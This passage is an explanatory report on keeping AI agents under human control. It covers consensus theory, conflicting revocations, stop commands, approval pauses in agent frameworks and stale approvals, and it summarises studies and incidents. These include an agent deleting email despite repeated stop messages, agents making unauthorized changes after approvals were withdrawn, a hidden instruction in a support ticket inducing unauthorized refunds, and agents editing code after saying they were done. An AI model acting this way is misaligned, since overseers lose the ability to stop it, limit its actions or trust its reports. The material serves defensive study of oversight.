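The FLP theorem, named after Fischer, Lynch and Paterson, is one of two theorems that limit what any such design can guarantee. It covers deterministic procedures for choosing between two values, where either value is a possible outcome but a single run can never produce both. If there are no clocks, message delays have no limit and one process may stop, every such procedure has at least one possible run in which no process ever decides.

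The proof first shows that, from some set of starting proposals, either result is possible. Suppose instead that every set led to a fixed result, with the servers choosing between the engineer and the owner. If the proposals are changed one server at a time, from a set that selects the engineer to one that selects the owner, at some point a single server's proposal changes the result. But if that server is silent from the start, the others receive the same messages either way and must make the same choice, which contradicts the assumption. Fischer and colleagues then showed that each delivery can always be timed so that both results stay possible forever.

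FLP implies that the servers may never choose a controller, though a protocol can still ensure that they never choose two. In practice, Raft's random waits make repeated ties unlikely. An agent cut off from its overseers may hear nothing because people or servers are still deciding, and without timing assumptions no protocol can guarantee an answer. The agent therefore needs a deadline and a safe state to enter if the deadline passes.

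Eric Brewer proposed the CAP theorem as a conjecture in 2000. People often summarize it as "pick two" of consistency, availability and partition tolerance. Gilbert and Lynch state it more exactly in *Perspectives on the CAP Theorem*. If a network can lose messages, no service that lets clients read and write a shared value can guarantee both that every request eventually gets a response and that every response matches what one central machine would have given.

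The proof starts with one server cut off from the rest. A client writes one of two values to that server, and then another client asks one of the other servers for the value. The second server has received the same messages whichever value was written, so it can either return a guess, which may be wrong, or never answer.

For the operations agent, the shared value might be its permission to delete order logs. Once the link fails, the agent can't tell whether somebody has since revoked that permission. It can delete the logs and risk defying a revocation, or wait and risk a full disk. A more capable model would face the same choice, because news of a revocation couldn't reach it either.

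Gilbert and Lynch note that neither the FLP theorem nor the CAP theorem implies the other. FLP holds even if no message is ever lost, while CAP concerns an easier task than consensus.

A lease gets around the problem until it expires, but it relies on clocks, which FLP assumes the processes don't have.

The choice between availability and consistency can also differ between actions. Gilbert and Lynch describe systems that give up availability for some operations and consistency for others, and note that some requests, such as returning π to 100 decimal places, need no coordination. A cut-off agent could keep measuring disk space and drafting reports, and perhaps add temporary storage, but stop deleting logs and sending emails.

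### Dishonest or compromised members

Raft is designed for servers that fail by stopping, but a compromised server can keep running and send conflicting messages to different members. Lamport, Shostak and Pease showed in *The Byzantine Generals Problem* that when messages are unsigned, honest members are guaranteed to agree only if they make up more than two-thirds of the group. A group therefore needs at least 3f + 1 members to tolerate f dishonest ones.

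Lecture slides from Imperial College London explain why three members can't reliably agree if one of them may lie. To apply this to the operations agent, suppose the engineer sends an order to the service owner and the scheduling agent, who then compare what they received. If an attacker controls the scheduling agent, the engineer may send "stop" to both, but the scheduling agent tells the owner it received "continue". If the attacker controls the engineer's account instead, the account can send "stop" to the owner and "continue" to the scheduling agent, which truthfully reports "continue" to the owner. The owner receives the same messages in both cases, so can't tell which one is lying. If the owner follows the order received directly from the engineer, it correctly stops in the first case. But in the second case, the scheduling agent follows the same rule and continues while the owner stops,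 even though both are honest.

The number 3f + 1 also follows from counting overlaps. In a group of n, up to f members may never reply, so the group can't wait for more than n − f replies. Any two sets of n − f members share at least n − 2f members. To ensure that at least one of these is honest, n − 2f must be greater than f, so n must be greater than 3f. With four members and one liar, any two groups of three share at least two members, and at least one of those is honest.

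If messages arrive within a known time, unforgeable signatures remove this limit, because the owner can demand to see the engineer's signed "continue". Neither method helps if the members fail together. For example, four copies of one language model that read the same poisoned document may count as four faults, not one.

Language models are also poor at reaching agreement by discussion, at least the small ones that researchers have tested. In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) asked groups of 4, 8 or 16 agents to settle on one whole number between 0 and 50. The agents had no reason to prefer any number, and none was dishonest. Only 41.6% of 600 runs ended in valid agreement within 50 rounds. Qwen3-14B succeeded in 67.4% of its runs and Qwen3-8B in 15.8%. Most failed runs ran out of time rather than ending in agreement on a bad value. Merely mentioning in the prompt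 that dishonest agents might exist cut the larger model's success rate from 75.4% to 59.1%.

Anand and Pappas (2026) found in *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* that groups using a small Llama model often failed even when they satisfied the 3f + 1 rule. The theorem guarantees only that a working procedure exists, not that agents will find it by talking. The honest agents agreed in nearly every run when ordinary software discarded the f highest and f lowest proposals before showing them the rest. The test favoured this filter because the dishonest agents pushed towards the extremes. The filter wouldn't help to choose a controller, since the candidates have no highest and lowest values to discard. Stronger models would probably agree more often, but a company has little reason to settle authority by conversation when Raft can do it.

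### Two administrators who remove each other

At 03:10 the service owner decides that someone has stolen the engineer's account and revokes the engineer's authority over the agent. At the same moment, the engineer does the same to the owner. Each order is valid only if the other hasn't already taken effect.

A single Raft log puts competing orders in sequence. After the first takes effect, the system rejects the second because its sender no longer has the authority to give it. This makes the outcome clear, but someone with stolen credentials and a fast script may well get their order in first.

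Agreeing on who is in control is harder in systems where each participant keeps a copy of the data and can change it while offline. *ERA* (Dougal, 2026) examines this problem in group messaging, where administrators can *backdate* an order by writing it as if they hadn't yet received their own removal. A removed administrator can use this to issue an order removing the person who removed them. If the software accepts both removals, that person is removed too, and if it rejects both, the removed administrator has cancelled their own removal. Ranking administrators by seniority prevents a junior from ever removing a stolen senior account. Sorting orders by a timestamp or a code computed from their contents lets an attacker adjust an order until it sorts first. A vote among administrators fails if an attacker can create extra administrator accounts.

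Dougal argues that no rule based on the messages alone can work, because an honest coincidence and a backdated retaliation leave identical records. Dougal instead proposes a neutral arbiter that periodically publishes a signed statement of which orders it has received. Any order that arrives later ranks after those, whatever date it carries. People can keep working while the arbiter is offline, but recent changes remain provisional. If the arbiter signs two conflicting statements, its signatures prove the misconduct. The arbiter only establishes the sequence of orders, though, so it can't stop a thief who acts first.

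Other systems prevent authorities from revoking each other by making some authority permanent. Matrix, a messaging protocol, has a Creator role that nobody can revoke, including its holder. *Building secure distributed applications the DECENT way* (2020) forbids revoking the components that revoke others, partly because it would be unclear which of two mutual revocations should take precedence. The drawback is that a permanent account keeps its authority even if it is stolen.

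The operations agent would be safer if the engineer and the owner could each freeze the other's authority, but only the security team could remove it. If both froze each other, the agent would go to its safe state regardless of who acted first, and someone from security would have to get up to resolve the dispute. A thief could still use a freeze to halt the agent's work, but could not take control of the agent.

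### When one writer is enough

Consensus needs at least three machines to survive the loss of one, and a majority must respond to every change. If a single process makes all the changes, one at a time, consensus is unnecessary. The gateway's own database can fill this role by raising the epoch and recording the controller in one transaction. Gray and Cheriton's file server granted its leases in the same way.

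The drawback is that nobody can take over while the writer is down. That is often acceptable, because if the gateway is down too, the agent can't act, so the handover can wait. A person can start a backup after making sure the old machine is off. This is slower than an election, and it is safe only if the person does check.

Consensus is worth the added complexity when authority must transfer within seconds and nobody is available to do it, or when the record must survive the loss of a data center. Even then, a company should use an existing service instead of writing one. The builders of Google's Chubby, quoted by Ongaro and Ousterhout, found that a working system had to depart so far from the description of Paxos that it would end up relying on an unproven protocol. Large systems typically use a small consensus service to choose one leader, which then makes most decisions alone.

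Extra voters help only if they fail independently. Dougal analyzed 213,490 Matrix groups with at least three privileged users and found that most administrators of a group use the same server domain. Requiring a majority of domains would therefore make little difference to reliability.

### Putting one agent in charge of safety

Teams of agents can also fail because none of them acts as the controller. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews et al., 2026) compared single agents with teams on tasks where a safety goal conflicted with a business goal. In one task, the agents built a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch 95% of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient, which was impossible. Each team had a project manager and eight coders, all running the same Claude model.

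With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the team's program caught 59 percentage points fewer of the sepsis cases than the single agent's did. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, but only 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. On a news recommendation task, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, so results on one task don't predict results on another.

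A group chat helped two models somewhat on the sepsis task, but it didn't reliably close the gap. Neither did having agents review each other's work, even when reviewers were told to look for safety problems. Telling every coder that they were personally responsible for the whole system's safety didn't work either. Naming one coder as safety lead, with the power to change any file, worked for three of the five models and had mixed results for the other two. Combining a lead with a written safety specification from the manager was the most reliable approach, although it still left Opus 4.6 short by 8 points on the news task.

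Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams kept to their own modules, tested the complete program less often and were less likely to fix the harm they found. On the sepsis task, the single agent's estimated advantage fell from 24 points to 4 after the researchers accounted for how often agents tested the program, found the harm and tried to fix it. The evidence for this explanation was weaker on the news task.

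These experiments tested neglected duties, not conflicting commands, and used only Claude models, but they suggest that a named person or agent needs the power to act as well as the title. In another version, coders had to report safety concerns to the project manager, who was responsible for deciding what to do. That didn't eliminate the gap, perhaps partly because the manager could read the team's files but not edit them.

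## Stop, pause and cancel commands that arrive while the agent is acting

In February 2026, Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, tried to stop an AI agent from deleting her email and couldn't do it from her phone. She had connected OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, to her inbox and told it to suggest deletions but do nothing until she agreed. Nobody else was giving the agent orders, so there was no doubt about who was in control. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, reproduced her posts and described the screenshot of the conversation. At 6:00 p.m. Yue asked the agent what it was doing. Over the next three minutes she sent "Do not do that", "Stop don't do anything" and "STOP OPENCLAW". The agent kept issuing commands to clear out old mail, and she ran to the computer hosting it, in her words, "like I was defusing a bomb".

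The arrangement had worked for weeks on a test inbox, according to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*. Yue said the deleting began because her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which the software shortens a long conversation to make room for more, and the instruction to wait dropped out. How much mail she lost is less certain. The OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), an entry with an AI-written summary, puts it at hundreds of emails. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* says only that the agent "reportedly" tried to delete them.

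The stop messages probably failed because the software Yue was using treated all three as ordinary conversation. In release notes for a test version numbered 24 February, the day after Willison's post, OpenClaw (2026) added "stop openclaw" and the exact phrase "do not do that" to the messages that abort a run. A later help page, OpenClaw's *Chat commands, aborting tasks, and stopping a run*, also lists "stop don't do anything". The release notes don't mention Yue, so they support this explanation but don't prove it.

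### Messages and stop commands

OpenClaw's *Steering queue*, which documents a later version, explains how the software handles an ordinary message that arrives mid-task. By default, the software passes the message to the model at the next suitable point, which OpenClaw calls steering. Any tool call already running finishes first. If the model requested several calls in sequence, the software skips those that haven't started so that the model can read the message. If the calls run in parallel, all of them finish first. If someone types "stop, those are the wrong customers" while the agent is sending a batch of emails in parallel, the whole batch goes out before the model reads the message. Even then, the agent stops only if the model understands the message and complies.

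A real stop command, such as "/stop", cancels the run through a separate path that doesn't involve the model. It also clears queued messages and stops any sub-agents, according to *fix(auto-reply): expand standalone stop phrases*, the code change that added the new triggers. Commands the agent started in the background need a separate instruction to end them.

Recognizing more phrases helps only when the phrase is the entire message. Looser matching could halt a database repair because someone wrote "stop sending me the daily report." The operations agent's principals would be better off with a button that sends the stop straight to the gateway.

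Steering also makes it unclear who is in control. If the service owner sends a message into a run that the on-call engineer started, OpenClaw by default keeps the engineer's permissions for that run, so the owner can influence actions that only the engineer has permission to take. Operators can turn this off, but then the owner's message waits for its own turn and can't stop the current run. Replit's *Steer or queue follow-up messages* describes a similar choice for that company's coding agent.

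### Four promises of a stop control

Most developers build agents with a framework, a toolkit that runs the model's tool calls and provides controls for approving, canceling or timing out a run. Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, tested whether those controls do what their names suggest. The paper sets out four promises:

- B1: while a run waits for a person's approval, none of the actions under that control takes effect.
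- B2: an action that the person rejects never takes effect.
- B3: when a run resumes, each action takes effect at most once.
- B4: once the caller learns that a run has been canceled or has timed out, nothing further from it takes effect.

These are all safety properties, so a control that left every request waiting forever would satisfy them.

Khan inferred these promises from the controls' names, practitioners' guides and the documentation, such as a description of LangGraph's approval control as a way to "pause graph execution". No framework states them in these words, so a failure means that the software does less than an operator would expect. Its maintainers may consider some of the behavior intended.

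The tests used small programs with no language model, so the results depended only on the framework. Each program wrote to a log when an action took effect, and Khan decided beforehand what would count as a failure. The frameworks were LangGraph (Python 1.2.7 and JavaScript 1.4.7), LlamaIndex Workflows 0.14.23, Microsoft Agent Framework 1.10.0, OpenAI Agents SDK 0.17.7 and CrewAI 1.15.1.

| Framework | Parallel action ran during approval pause | Action repeated on resuming | Action landed after cancellation | Action landed after reported timeout |
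|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | Yes | Yes | Yes, on a thread | Yes |
| LangGraph.js | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| LlamaIndex Workflows | Yes | No | Yes, on a thread | No |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | Yes | No | Yes, on a thread | Yes |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Yes | No | Yes, on a thread | No |
| CrewAI | No approval before actions | Not tested | Yes, on a thread | No, but the report came late |

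CrewAI asks for a person's feedback only after a tool has run, so it has no approval pause to get around.

### How an action gets past an approval

Suppose the operations agent plans two actions in one step. It will delete a group of closed accounts, which needs the service owner's approval, and email the customers to say their data is gone.

1. The framework starts both branches of the step in parallel.
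2. The deletion branch reaches its approval point and pauses.
3. The email branch has no approval point, so it sends the emails.
4. The step ends, and the framework shows the owner the request.
5. The owner rejects the deletion. The accounts still exist, but the customers have been told otherwise.

The emails go out before the owner can answer, so reacting faster wouldn't help. Khan found in one test that a real web request arrived 512 milliseconds before a scripted rejection.

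To check that this wasn't peculiar to hand-built examples, Khan generated 1,000 random workflows in LangGraph, each with one approval point. All 577 actions that shared a step with the approval point took effect during the pause. None of the 331 parallel actions in later steps did, nor did any of the 363 actions that came after the approval point on its own path.

Those 363 actions help show how serious the fault is. An action placed after the approval point waits properly, and the leak affects only actions alongside it. This will surprise an operator who expects the approval to pause the whole agent, but not one who expects it to cover a single action. Developers can avoid much of the trouble by placing every action after the approval it depends on, though they have to foresee which actions those are.

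Khan also argues that frameworks can't fix this without a tradeoff. If branches run in parallel and an approval pauses only its own branch, the others must either wait, which loses the benefit of parallelism, or risk acting before the decision. A separate component can avoid this tradeoff by checking whether each action is permitted at the effect boundary.

### How often models trigger it

The leak needs a model that requests a consequential action in the same turn as something else. Khan gave four models three tasks that tended to produce such plans, then ran the plans in a LangGraph workflow with the consequential action on a branch beside an approval pause. The action took effect during the pause in 215 of 1,200 runs:

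| Model | Leaks in 300 runs |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 133 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 56 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26 |
| DeepSeek's chat model | 0 |

Every run in which the model produced the risky plan ended in a leak. Khan acknowledges that this follows almost automatically from how the workflow was built, so the 215 is a count of how often the models produced the plan. GPT-4o leaked at similar rates in LlamaIndex Workflows (121 of 300 runs) and LangGraph.js (143 of 300).

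The rate was much lower on ordinary work. Khan examined 431 turns on τ-bench, a set of retail and airline customer-service tasks written by other researchers. The models mostly looked things up in parallel and then made changes one at a time. None of the 71 turns that included a consequential action combined it with a harmless look-up. GPT-4o requested two or more changes at once in 9 of its 52 such turns, and Claude never did.

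But whether a model requests several actions at once depends on the job. When Khan gave GPT-4o five jobs that each called for two separate actions, such as releasing software and announcing it, the model requested both at once in all 500 runs. Deleting accounts and emailing their owners is the same kind of job. An attacker can also cause a model to request actions together. When a support ticket contained a hidden instruction, GPT-4o requested an unauthorized refund alongside its look-ups in 95 of 100 runs, though Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in only 7.

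Nobody knows how often this happens in real companies. Khan found 13 public reports of stop controls failing, including repeated actions and runs that continued after cancellation. In none of them did a user describe an action taking effect while they were deciding, though users might not notice this. GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 are also well behind current models, which may plan differently, and later versions of the frameworks may behave better.

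### Actions that repeat or arrive late

In both versions of LangGraph, approving a request can make the agent repeat an action, because the framework restarts the paused step from its beginning when the run resumes. If that step sends an email and then asks for approval, the customer gets a second email as soon as someone approves. LangGraph's documentation includes a warning about this. In Khan's separate tests of resumed agents, LangGraph didn't repeat finished work after a planned pause. The two results are consistent because a step that pauses partway isn't finished. The frameworks from LlamaIndex, Microsoft and OpenAI avoid the problem by saving what each run has completed.

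Whether cancellation works can depend on how a developer wrote the tool. Python can run a tool as a cooperative task, which the framework can interrupt while the task is waiting, or on a separate thread, which the framework can't safely interrupt. In all five Python frameworks, Khan found that a tool on a thread still completed its action after the caller had been notified of the cancellation. In LangGraph.js, even a cooperative task did so. The person who presses "cancel" can't see which kind of tool is running.

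The frameworks varied more in how they handled timeouts. Microsoft's framework and both versions of LangGraph let an action take effect after the caller had received a timeout error. Neither Microsoft's framework nor the Python LangGraph had a deadline for a whole run, so Khan had to add one from outside. CrewAI kept the caller waiting past the deadline until the action had finished. OpenAI's framework rejects a timeout on a tool that it can't interrupt. This design is sensible because the developer learns about the limitation while building the agent instead of during an emergency.

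Khan ran the same tests on Temporal, a system that records each completed piece of work so that a job can survive crashes, and found that it didn't solve all of these problems. Temporal didn't repeat a completed action even when forced to replay a job's whole history, but a parallel action still took effect during an approval wait, which its documentation doesn't claim to prevent. Temporal delivers cancellations in reply to heartbeats, so a blocking task that sent none completed its action after cancellation, while the same task stopped properly when it sent them. Work that had timed out could also finish later.

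### SoundGate

Khan's repair is SoundGate, a small program that runs outside the framework. A wrapper around each tool asks SoundGate for permission and carries out the action only if the answer is "release". Each request names the run and a key for the action, such as "refund for order 5512". SoundGate then checks the following in order:

1. If someone has canceled the run, it refuses.
2. If it has already released this action in this run, it refuses the duplicate.
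3. If someone has rejected the action, it refuses.
4. If the action needs approval, it holds the request until someone decides.
5. Otherwise, it releases the action.

Cancellation comes first so that a tool still running on a thread can't act on an earlier approval. The agent can go on reading data and planning while a request is on hold. If nobody answers by a deadline, a separate timer can reject the request, and a late approval then has no effect. If SoundGate is down, the wrapper blocks the action.

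With SoundGate in place, none of the 1,200 live runs leaked. Khan also ran 20 customer-service tasks with automatic approval to see whether SoundGate interfered with legitimate work. All 20 changes the agent requested went through, typically with a delay of about a millisecond.

Khan proved that a mathematical model of SoundGate's rules for admitting actions keeps its safety properties for any number of runs and actions, and a computer search of about 75 million states found no violation. The evidence that the actual program matches this model comes from testing. The two gave the same answers in 12 million random operations, and another tool checked small cases in which two threads use the program at once. The work exposed two bugs, one of which could have released the same action twice. The proofs don't cover the compiler, the network connection, the disk or the wrappers.

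All of this depends on complete mediation. The wrapper is only 22 lines of Python, but finding every tool that needs one is harder, and any tool the developers miss will run unchecked. Khan therefore also used the operating system to block the agent's tools from every network address except SoundGate's, and to restrict their access to files and local connections. A missed tool then fails with an error, which someone will notice. A company that blocks network access this way needs a trusted program outside the restrictions to make external calls, much like the gateway that holds the only credentials.

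SoundGate can't recall an action it has released, so it wouldn't have helped with batch four of the customer purge. Each of its cancellations also applies to only one run. When the scheduling agent restarted the purge at 22:35, it could have used a new run name, and neither the cancellation nor any earlier rejection would have carried over. The service owner wanted to stop the purge, whichever run it was in, so the company's gateway should record the stop against the job and the accounts it affects.

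### When the agent says it has finished

An agent's statement that it has nothing more to do is poor evidence that it has stopped. In *Your Wish Is My Commit*, Jiang, Sabouri and colleagues (2026) tested five models on 60 small Java projects that were already in good shape. A simulated user asked the agent ten times in a row to refactor the code (reorganize it without changing what it does). The researchers counted how often the agent changed the code in turns where it indicated that no more changes were needed. Claude Opus 4.8 did so in 71.7% of these turns on student coursework and 24.3% on short algorithms, compared with 4.0% for GPT-5.5 on the algorithms.

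These agents weren't disobeying a stop order, because the user kept asking for more. The 71.7% may also overstate how often an agent contradicted itself. Jiang and colleagues identified the statements by searching for key phrases, and such a search can flag both "I won't change this" and "I have made one last edit, and nothing more is needed". Only the first contradicts an edit in the same turn. Across all the tests, about 28% of the flagged turns included edits, but the figures don't show how many of those turns were contradictory.

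Opus also had trouble staying stopped. On the algorithms, it reached its first turn without edits after about three requests on average, sooner than any other model. But as the requests continued, it went on to change lines amounting to 6.69 times the length of the original code. Agents can also continue unprompted. *Termination Lag* (2026) found that the coding agents it measured took a median of 35–60% of their steps after first producing a correct fix.

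The gateway's log is a better source than the agent on whether work has stopped. A useful reply to the service owner at 22:31 would have come from the gateway and listed six batches as blocked, three as finished, and one as sent to the database with its outcome unknown.

### Stops in any order, restarts with a new grant

Orders to delete and to preserve conflict, so someone has to decide which comes first. Stop orders don't conflict with one another. Let S be the set of stop orders that a gateway has received for a job, and let the job proceed only if S is empty. A new stop *a* changes S to S ∪ {*a*}, and for any two stops *a* and *b*:

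(S ∪ {a}) ∪ {b} = (S ∪ {b}) ∪ {a}

(S ∪ {a}) ∪ {a} = S ∪ {a}

The first line means that the order of arrival doesn't matter, and the second that a repeated stop changes nothing, so a service owner can press the button five times with the same effect as pressing it once. Two gateways that receive the same stops in different orders end up with the same set, so each can obey a stop immediately without a vote or a shared clock. SoundGate relies on the same property. Once someone closes a run, it stays closed, and a late request from it fails whatever arrived in between.

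The order of a stop and an action still matters. A gateway that is cut off from the network won't receive the stop, so it still needs leases that expire.

A restart is different because it removes something. Suppose that a restart simply clears all the stops:

- **22:31:10** The service owner stops the purge because there are active accounts on the list.
- **22:40:00** The owner has corrected the list and orders a restart. The connection drops, and the order waits on the owner's laptop.
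- **22:41:00** The owner finds another mistake and stops the purge again, this time by phone.
- **22:43:00** The laptop reconnects and sends the restart. The purge resumes with a faulty list.

If the restart lists the stops it lifts, as the five overseers' restart approvals should, the delayed restart lifts only the 22:31 stop, and the 22:41 stop remains in force. The gateway can keep the lifted stops in a second set, L, and block the job while S contains any stop that isn't in L. Both sets only grow, so late or repeated messages are harmless here too.

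Lifting the stops unblocks the job but doesn't give anyone authority to run it. The engineer's lease may have expired, or someone else may have taken over. The job therefore also needs a new grant from the authority record, with a new epoch so that requests still waiting from before the stop can't run once it is lifted. The agent has to resubmit the remaining batches using the corrected list. The scheduling agent's automatic retry at 22:35 would have failed because it neither identified a stop to lift nor included a new grant. The company decides separately how many people must approve the restart.

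The gateway can also accept stop orders from people whose other commands it would refuse. Suppose the night engineer's laptop reconnects at 09:06 and sends an order to stop moving the database. The gateway would refuse any other command with such an old epoch. But refusing a stop that was needed may lose the data, so it is safer to risk the few minutes' delay that an unneeded stop often causes. The gateway could treat the order as a temporary hold and ask the day engineer whether to lift it. The order has to name the job it was meant for, or a late stop for last night's work could halt this morning's repair.

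### Immediate and orderly stops

An immediate stop blocks everything at once, while an orderly stop lets the agent reach its safe state first. Suppose the agent is moving customers' addresses from the orders table to a table of their own. It copies the addresses in batches, switches the store's eight web servers to the new table one at a time, and then deletes the old column. The effect of a stop depends on when it arrives:

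| When the stop arrives | Immediate stop | Orderly stop |
|---|---|---|
| During the copying | The store works as before, with a partial copy left over | The agent finishes the current batch and records its place |
| With three of eight servers switched | Customers' new addresses go to two different tables | The agent switches three servers back, or the other five over |
| During the deletion of the old column | The deletion may still go through | The agent waits for the database's answer and reports it |

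In the middle row, a command meant to prevent harm creates a split brain in the data. If the whole change were one database transaction, an immediate stop would be safe because the database would undo the unfinished work. But a transaction that long could block customers' orders while it ran, and it couldn't include the settings on the web servers. Payments have the same problem. Khan notes that if someone approves a card authorization and then rejects the capture that would collect the money, the authorization remains in place until something cancels it.

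An immediate stop is right when each further second does damage, such as when the agent is emailing the wrong customers or an intruder is giving it orders. Industrial machines often have both an immediate stop, which cuts the power at once, and an orderly one, which brakes under power and then cuts it. The agent's principals need the same choice, and each job needs a default for when a person has no time to choose. The default should be immediate for the purge and orderly for the switch between tables.

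If one principal issues an orderly stop and another issues an immediate one, the gateway should apply the immediate one. The result is then the same whichever command arrives first.

An orderly stop needs limits, because otherwise an agent could keep working under the label of clean-up. SoundGate doesn't provide for an orderly stop. Once someone cancels a run, it rejects everything from that run, including the commands that would switch the three servers back. The company could authorize a separate clean-up run in advance, with a short list of permitted steps and a deadline, like the expiry of a lease. After the deadline, the gateway would call an engineer.

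A pause stops a job in an orderly way and keeps its place so that it can continue, whereas a cancellation abandons the job. An agent that is copying customer addresses to a new table can safely pause for a while, but customers will keep moving house. After an hour, some addresses in the new table will be out of date, and the agent will have to compare the two tables before it continues.

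## Approvals, edits and instructions based on outdated information

An agent that resumes after a pause may find that the data has changed. Similarly, the facts behind an approval may no longer hold, even if the person who gave it is still in control and has not changed their mind.

- **10:00** The on-call engineer approves the agent's request to delete db-3, a replica (a copy of the orders database on another server) that the company no longer needs.
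- **10:04** The primary, the server that takes customers' orders, fails. The cluster software makes db-3 the new primary.
- **10:05** The agent deletes db-3.

Leases and fencing don't prevent this. The engineer's lease is valid, and the epoch is current because authority never changed hands. Programmers call this a *time-of-check to time-of-use* fault, in which a program checks a condition, the condition changes, and the program acts as if it still held. In the classic case, a program checks whether a user may open a file and then opens the file by name, but between the two steps an attacker makes the name point to a different file.

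### Tying an approval to what the person saw

The gateway can catch the fault by storing the exact command the engineer approved and the version of the state it applied to:

```
when the gateway shows a request to a person:
    request.command = exact command, target and arguments
    request.version = target.version

when the person approves:
    store the request as an unused approval

when the agent submits the command:
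begin transaction
    if the approval is used, expired or revoked: refuse
    if command != approval.command: refuse
    if target.version != approval.version: refuse
    mark the approval as used
    carry out the command
end transaction
```

If db-3 was at version 7 at 10:00 and its promotion raised the version to 8, the gateway rejects the deletion at 10:05 and can show the engineer what changed. The gateway has to record the version when it displays the request, not when the engineer clicks, or it would miss a promotion that happened while the engineer was reading.

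Deciding which changes should raise the version number is harder than checking the number. If every customer order raised it, an approval might stay valid for less than a second. If only changes to the table structure raised it, the promotion would leave it unchanged and the deletion would go ahead. For a deletion, the number should rise when there is a change in the server's role, in which other servers copy from it, or in whether a recent backup exists.

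*Beyond Approved Actions* (2026) describes a similar rule for payments. If someone approves paying an invoice and the company then blocks the vendor, the old approval no longer permits the payment. *L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) describes an Amazon system that applies the idea to build scripts. In that system, a person's approval is a hash, a short code computed from the bytes the person read, so any later edit to the script cancels the approval.

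A gateway must apply all of these checks to the same approval, or it can allow an action that no single approval covers. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) gives a case that is easy to adapt to the replica. The engineer approves the deletion at version 7. The database moves to version 8, and the service owner approves the deletion at that version but then withdraws. If the gateway checks separately for a live approval and for an approval naming version 8, the engineer's approval passes the first check and the owner's passes the second, so the gateway allows the deletion even though no live approval covers version 8.

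The transaction also requires one system to hold both the approval and the database's version. If they are in separate services, Santos-Grueiro has the approval service issue a single-use reservation for the exact action. The database uses up the reservation in the same step as it makes the change. The reservation expires after τ seconds. If each service's clock is within ε seconds of the true time, the database can't accept the reservation more than τ + 2ε seconds after it was issued. With a 30-second reservation and clocks accurate to one second, withdrawing the approval may have no effect for up to 32 seconds after the reservation is issued.

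Santos-Grueiro collected 17 security advisories for the agents Cursor, OpenClaw and Claude Code, covering flaws that have all since been fixed. In five, an approval stayed in force after something it depended on had changed. OpenClaw, for example, would run an approved script after someone had rewritten its contents. In the other twelve, nothing had changed, but the product did something the approval didn't cover, such as running a command with arguments it hadn't displayed. Two common toolkits, LangChain and OpenHands, ran approved actions without rereading either the approval or the external state.

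### How often agents act on outdated information

*Mind the Gap* (Lilienthal and Hong, 2025) was the first study of this fault in language-model agents. It examined 66 tasks involving banking, travel, office work and the messaging service Slack, and judged that in 56 of them the agent could check something and then act after it had changed, though this did not necessarily happen. Rewriting users' requests to discourage such plans only reduced their number from 55 to 53. Combining the check and the action into one tool call worked much better. It cut the average gap between them from 1.70 seconds to 0.07, because the model no longer had to run in between.

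Web pages change while an agent is deciding where to click. *Atomicity for Agents* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten open-source browser agents on five real websites and nine pages built for the study. In one test, the agents were told to buy a ticket if it cost no more than $600. The price rose from $500 to $700 while they were planning, and all ten bought it. Three agents that selected page elements by name instead of screen position avoided clicking on advertisements that had moved to where the target had been, but they did no better than the others with changing prices or expiring login codes.

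Jiang and colleagues then tried two remedies on one agent that had failed every case. A warning in its prompt about changing pages made no measurable difference. Software that monitored the page and checked for changes just before each action prevented the fault in all ten runs of each of the 14 cases. A gap of about 0.13 seconds remained between the check and the action, and a change at a random moment was about 77 times less likely to fall in that gap than in the roughly ten seconds of planning. The software also stops for harmless changes, such as a refreshed advertisement, cancelling the action and alerting the user each time. *Don't Sleep, Keep Watch* (2026) describes a less disruptive response, in which the agent receives a new screenshot and an instruction to decide again.

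*The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) listed only these two papers on the fault in its review. Neither measured delays caused by people, though an agent can easily use an engineer's approval five minutes or an hour after it was given.

Approvals can also become wrong through ordinary changes in a system. In *Approved Too Late*, Shraga, Eshel and Gorelik (2026) replayed recordings from five simulated self-adjusting systems, including a sensor network and a job dispatcher. Of the approvals that were correct when given, between 3.4% and 24.7% were wrong eight simulator steps later, with no attacker involved. The length of a step differs between systems, so the percentages can't be converted into a rate per minute.

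Their remedy estimates how long each approval will stay valid:

δ = min(δ_max, m / v)

Here m is the distance between the current reading and the limit, v is how fast the reading has recently been changing, and δ_max is a cap. Suppose the agent may write to a disk only while it is less than 90% full. If the disk is at 80% and has been filling by two percentage points a minute, the approval lasts five minutes. Setting lifetimes this way reduced the share of expired approvals to between 0% and 1.8%. Some reduction is unsurprising, since the method rejects approvals that have outlasted their estimated lifetime. In the one system where Shraga and colleagues checked, this didn't hurt overall performance. The estimate suits gradual changes. It wouldn't have saved db-3, because a server's role switches to "primary" all at once.

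### Whether models notice the change

Santos-Grueiro also tested whether models notice that an approval no longer holds. Five models worked through 18 tasks under a prompt that allowed a change only while the approval and its conditions still held. Partway through, the owner withdrew the approval or changed a fact it depended on. The table shows how many runs ended with an unauthorized change, out of 36 unless stated:

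| Model | No signal | Notice of the change | Status tool available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 | 15 | 26 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 | 10 | 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 | 0 | 22 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |

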